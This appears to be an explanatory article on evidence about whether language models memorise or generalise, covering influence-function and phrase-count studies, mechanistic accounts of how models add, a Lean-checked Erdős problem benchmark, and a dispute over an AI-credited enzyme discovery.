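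Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical questions, which it answered step by step. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated slopes. For each question, the researchers ranked the same 5 million training documents by influence.

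For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions. For the larger model, they contained the answer to 30%. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million documents. The answers to the intermediate steps didn't usually appear there either. In three of the four combinations of model and task, documents that influenced a model's response to one mathematical question tended to influence its responses to others of the same type. Each factual question depended on a largely separate set of documents. For most questions about slopes, the 100 most influential documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope in code or mathematical notation.

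This would be expected if the models learned a procedure from many demonstrations and applied it to new numbers, and it fits badly with the view that they copy the answer to a similar solved problem. However, influence functions for models of this size rely on heavy approximations, which treat the layers as independent and ignore the weights of the attention layers. Ruis and colleagues checked the method by removing the most influential documents from a smaller training stage and retraining, which reduced accuracy more than removing random documents did. They chose easy problems that the models could mostly solve, and documents about one kind of problem influenced others of the same kind. The result is therefore evidence that the models learned procedures for particular school exercises, rather than a general ability to reason.

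Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, reached a similar conclusion by counting phrases in the public training text of the Pythia models. They paired phrases in questions with closely related phrases in the answers. For each pair, they divided the number of documents containing both phrases by the number of times the question phrase occurred. They then checked whether the models gave higher probabilities to answers with higher ratios.

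The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for a broad examination that includes reasoning, and insignificant for translation. As models grew, it rose only for trivia, although larger models did better on every task. The researchers note that a correlation with frequency doesn't prove memorisation, because more relevant text could also help a model learn something general. Their results on mathematics are also weak evidence, since the models solved fewer than 5% of the problems and the researchers had to score how closely the working resembled a correct solution. Still, phrase counts and influence functions have different weaknesses, and both suggest that models depend more on specific documents for facts than for procedures.

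### Whether memorising comes first

Morris and colleagues propose that a language model memorises until it reaches its capacity and only then begins to generalise, because it has to save space by sharing information between examples. In their experiments, test error rose as the training set approached the model's capacity and fell once the set exceeded it, a pattern called double descent.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found the opposite order in small transformers that learned an artificial language. The language had 60 words, ten in each of six categories (A, B, C, D, E and U). Every sentence contained one word from each of A to E, in that order, with a U word at the beginning or the end. A model that assigns equal probability to every word needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits to encode a sentence.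 A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but nothing about which sentences were in its training set, needs 20.93 bits: one for the position of the U word and log₂ 10 for each of the six words. If a model needs fewer bits than that for a training sentence, it must have memorised something about that sentence.

Early in training, the number of bits fell towards 20.93 for both training sentences and new ones in all three sizes of network. The smallest network stayed near that level, but the largest later went well below it on training sentences while getting much worse on new ones. The largest network therefore learned the rule first and memorised examples later, as Bonnaire and colleagues' image generators did. In grokking, the order is reversed.

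In a second artificial language, words of category M were always followed by words of category N. The researchers gave the networks invented words whose vectors lay in the empty space between those of real words. Early in training, an invented word at the centre of category M led the network to predict N words, as if the whole region represented M. After long training, the largest network no longer did this, although it still mostly predicted N words after real M words. It seems to have replaced a general category with a set of memorised individual words.

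The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Morris and colleagues mainly varied the amount of data and looked at models after long training, whereas the newer paper followed models through training. Both results could hold if networks always learn the rule first and go on to memorise only when the training set is small enough. The experiments with artificial languages used tiny networks and rules without exceptions, so they can't show what happens with ordinary text. Large models usually train on far more text than they can store, which should favour learning the rule, but they may still go on to memorise passages that recur often.

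### Two accounts of addition

Addition is a good task for testing whether a language model has learned a procedure, because the answers are easy to check and the numbers are easy to vary. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has room to store the answers in a table instead. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and each answer takes about 7.6 bits, so the table would fill about four millionths of the model's capacity. Researchers who have examined GPT-J and similar models found no such table, but they gave two different accounts of how the models add.

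In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models use a collection of heuristics to solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They mainly studied Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They replaced the activations of one part at a time with those from a different problem and observed how the answer changed. A few attention heads, the separate components of an attention layer, carry the numbers and the operation to the end of the problem. The hidden layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. When the researchers kept only these parts and set all other activations to their averages, the model retained 96% of its score for the correct answer.

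Within these later layers, about 200 units per layer accounted for most of the calculation. Many of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and promote answers that fit it. One unit, for example, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. If another promotes answers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both, and a third unit that promotes results from 140 to 165 would leave 158. No single rule determines the answer, but each adds some support for the correct one.

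The researchers could assign 91% of the important units to a type of heuristic. On problems that fit a heuristic's pattern, switching off all the units of that type reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell less on other problems. On problems the model got wrong, the relevant units gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. A shortage of relevant heuristics did not cause these mistakes.

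The other account comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 represent a number *a* by its position along a line and on four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle forms a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, much as the modular-addition network does. For 26 + 48, each unit is 36° on the circle with a period of 10, so the last digits, 6 and 8, give 216° + 288° = 504°, which is the same as 144° and stands for 4. On the circle with a period of 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the sum is 93.6° + 172.8° = 266.4°, which stands for 74. As in modular addition, combining circles makes neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart.

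To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed one number in a sum, then replaced the model's activations for that number with the helix's values for the original one. In the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 with the model's real activations. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. A group of middle layers in GPT-J appears to build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

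| | Heuristics | Helix |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Mechanism | Many units each promote answers that fit a pattern | Layers turn the circles for two numbers into circles for their sum |
| Main intervention | Switch off the units for a pattern | Replace activations with values from the helix |
| Share of behaviour | Important parts alone keep 96% of the correct answer's score | Formulas for the important units keep about 75% of their performance |
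| Still unexplained | 9% of the important units fit no known pattern | How the layers combine the two sets of angles |

The 96% and 75% figures aren't comparable. The first shows that the researchers found the right parts of the network, but it would be just as high if those parts worked in some other way. The second comes from a stricter test of the proposed mechanism, because formulas based on the helix replaced the real inputs to the units. It still leaves a good deal unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that combines the angles, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models. They accept that rotation may be one of several methods the models use.

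Much of the evidence fits both accounts, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes them as two opposing camps. If a model represents numbers on circles, its units will tend to look like heuristics when researchers examine them one by one. For example, a unit that responds to even numbers is using the circle with a period of 2, and one that responds to a last digit of 8 is using the circle with a period of 10. The disagreement is about whether the units carry out one coordinated procedure or many independent rules. Nikankin and colleagues, who knew of earlier work on circles, consider the circles only part of a more complicated mechanism.

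A newer result suggests that at least one model uses a shared procedure. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answers questions about hours, days and months. To find the month three months after November, Llama adds 11 and 3 as ordinary numbers, using circles that suit decimal arithmetic, and then converts 14 to February, although it could have used a circle of twelve months. The researchers traced the addition to just 28 units. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such reuse justifies more trust in the model's answers to unfamiliar questions, since the same mechanism handles different kinds of sums.

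The reuse is evidence against the idea that the model has a separate set of rules for every kind of question, but it doesn't show that the shared mechanism is exact. GPT-J got only 80.5% of two-digit sums right and Llama 3.1 got 98.0%, whereas a correct algorithm would get them all. The main experiments also used numbers that the models read as single tokens, so they provide little evidence about sums of longer numbers. It seems most likely that these models learned real features of numbers and combine them by a general but imprecise method. The models are small and several years old, and newer ones may add differently.

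### Problems with no published answer

A model can't recite the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has built a test from open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked 68 that he considered important and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It may try each problem only once and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

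Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one with a proof and the other with a counterexample, and the other four solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. It solved the original two in every attempt (six attempts at one and four at the other), so those successes weren't lucky guesses. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's regularly updated page, lists 17 problems as solved by people or machines by late October. Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

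The models tested could not have recalled the answers, because nobody knew a proof of any of these statements in August 2026 and the models' training data ended by June. They had no internet access, only a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The automatic check also rejects arguments that are fluent but empty.

These precautions don't prevent a model from recombining known techniques, and the library supplies such techniques. A model could take a method from one paper, a lemma from another and a standard construction from its training text, and try combinations until the checker accepts one. Astra worked for about 15 hours on each of its two solutions in the official run, long enough for plenty of trial and error. But human mathematicians combine known techniques too, and choosing the right ones requires some grasp of which methods suit which problems. Quanta Magazine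 reports that an earlier AI proof drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques were soon used to solve other important problems.

The solutions rule out copying whole answers, but they don't show how the model found them. The failures are also hard to interpret, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. An earlier AI result on another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

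The organisers may also be unaware of an existing solution. In October 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't heard of. This is less likely for the 68 problems in the test, which Bloom chose for their importance, but "open" still means only that the people who keep the list don't know of a solution.

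### An enzyme that someone else was studying

Unpublished work is even harder to rule out, as a dispute in biology showed in September 2026. Anthropic announced that its Claude models had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours, and one found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual version of the enzyme.

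Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same system for four years without publishing its findings. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he told reporters that the team had regularly used Claude for writing and programming, and had shared key findings with it while doing so. He worries that later versions of the model learned from those conversations. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system and had not trained Claude on users' conversations.

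NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that no evidence has shown that Anthropic used Mestre's work. The pattern was in the DNA that the agents searched, so they could have found it without a hint. The enzyme was already known, and Anthropic's claim is about the pattern beside it.

A check of the published literature would have found no problem with the claim of a new discovery, but it could not have revealed that another team had described the system to the same company's models. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to find out whether those descriptions influenced the result. Anthropic could provide better evidence by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team first mentioned the system to Claude. If that model also picked out the pattern, his conversations could not have been the source.
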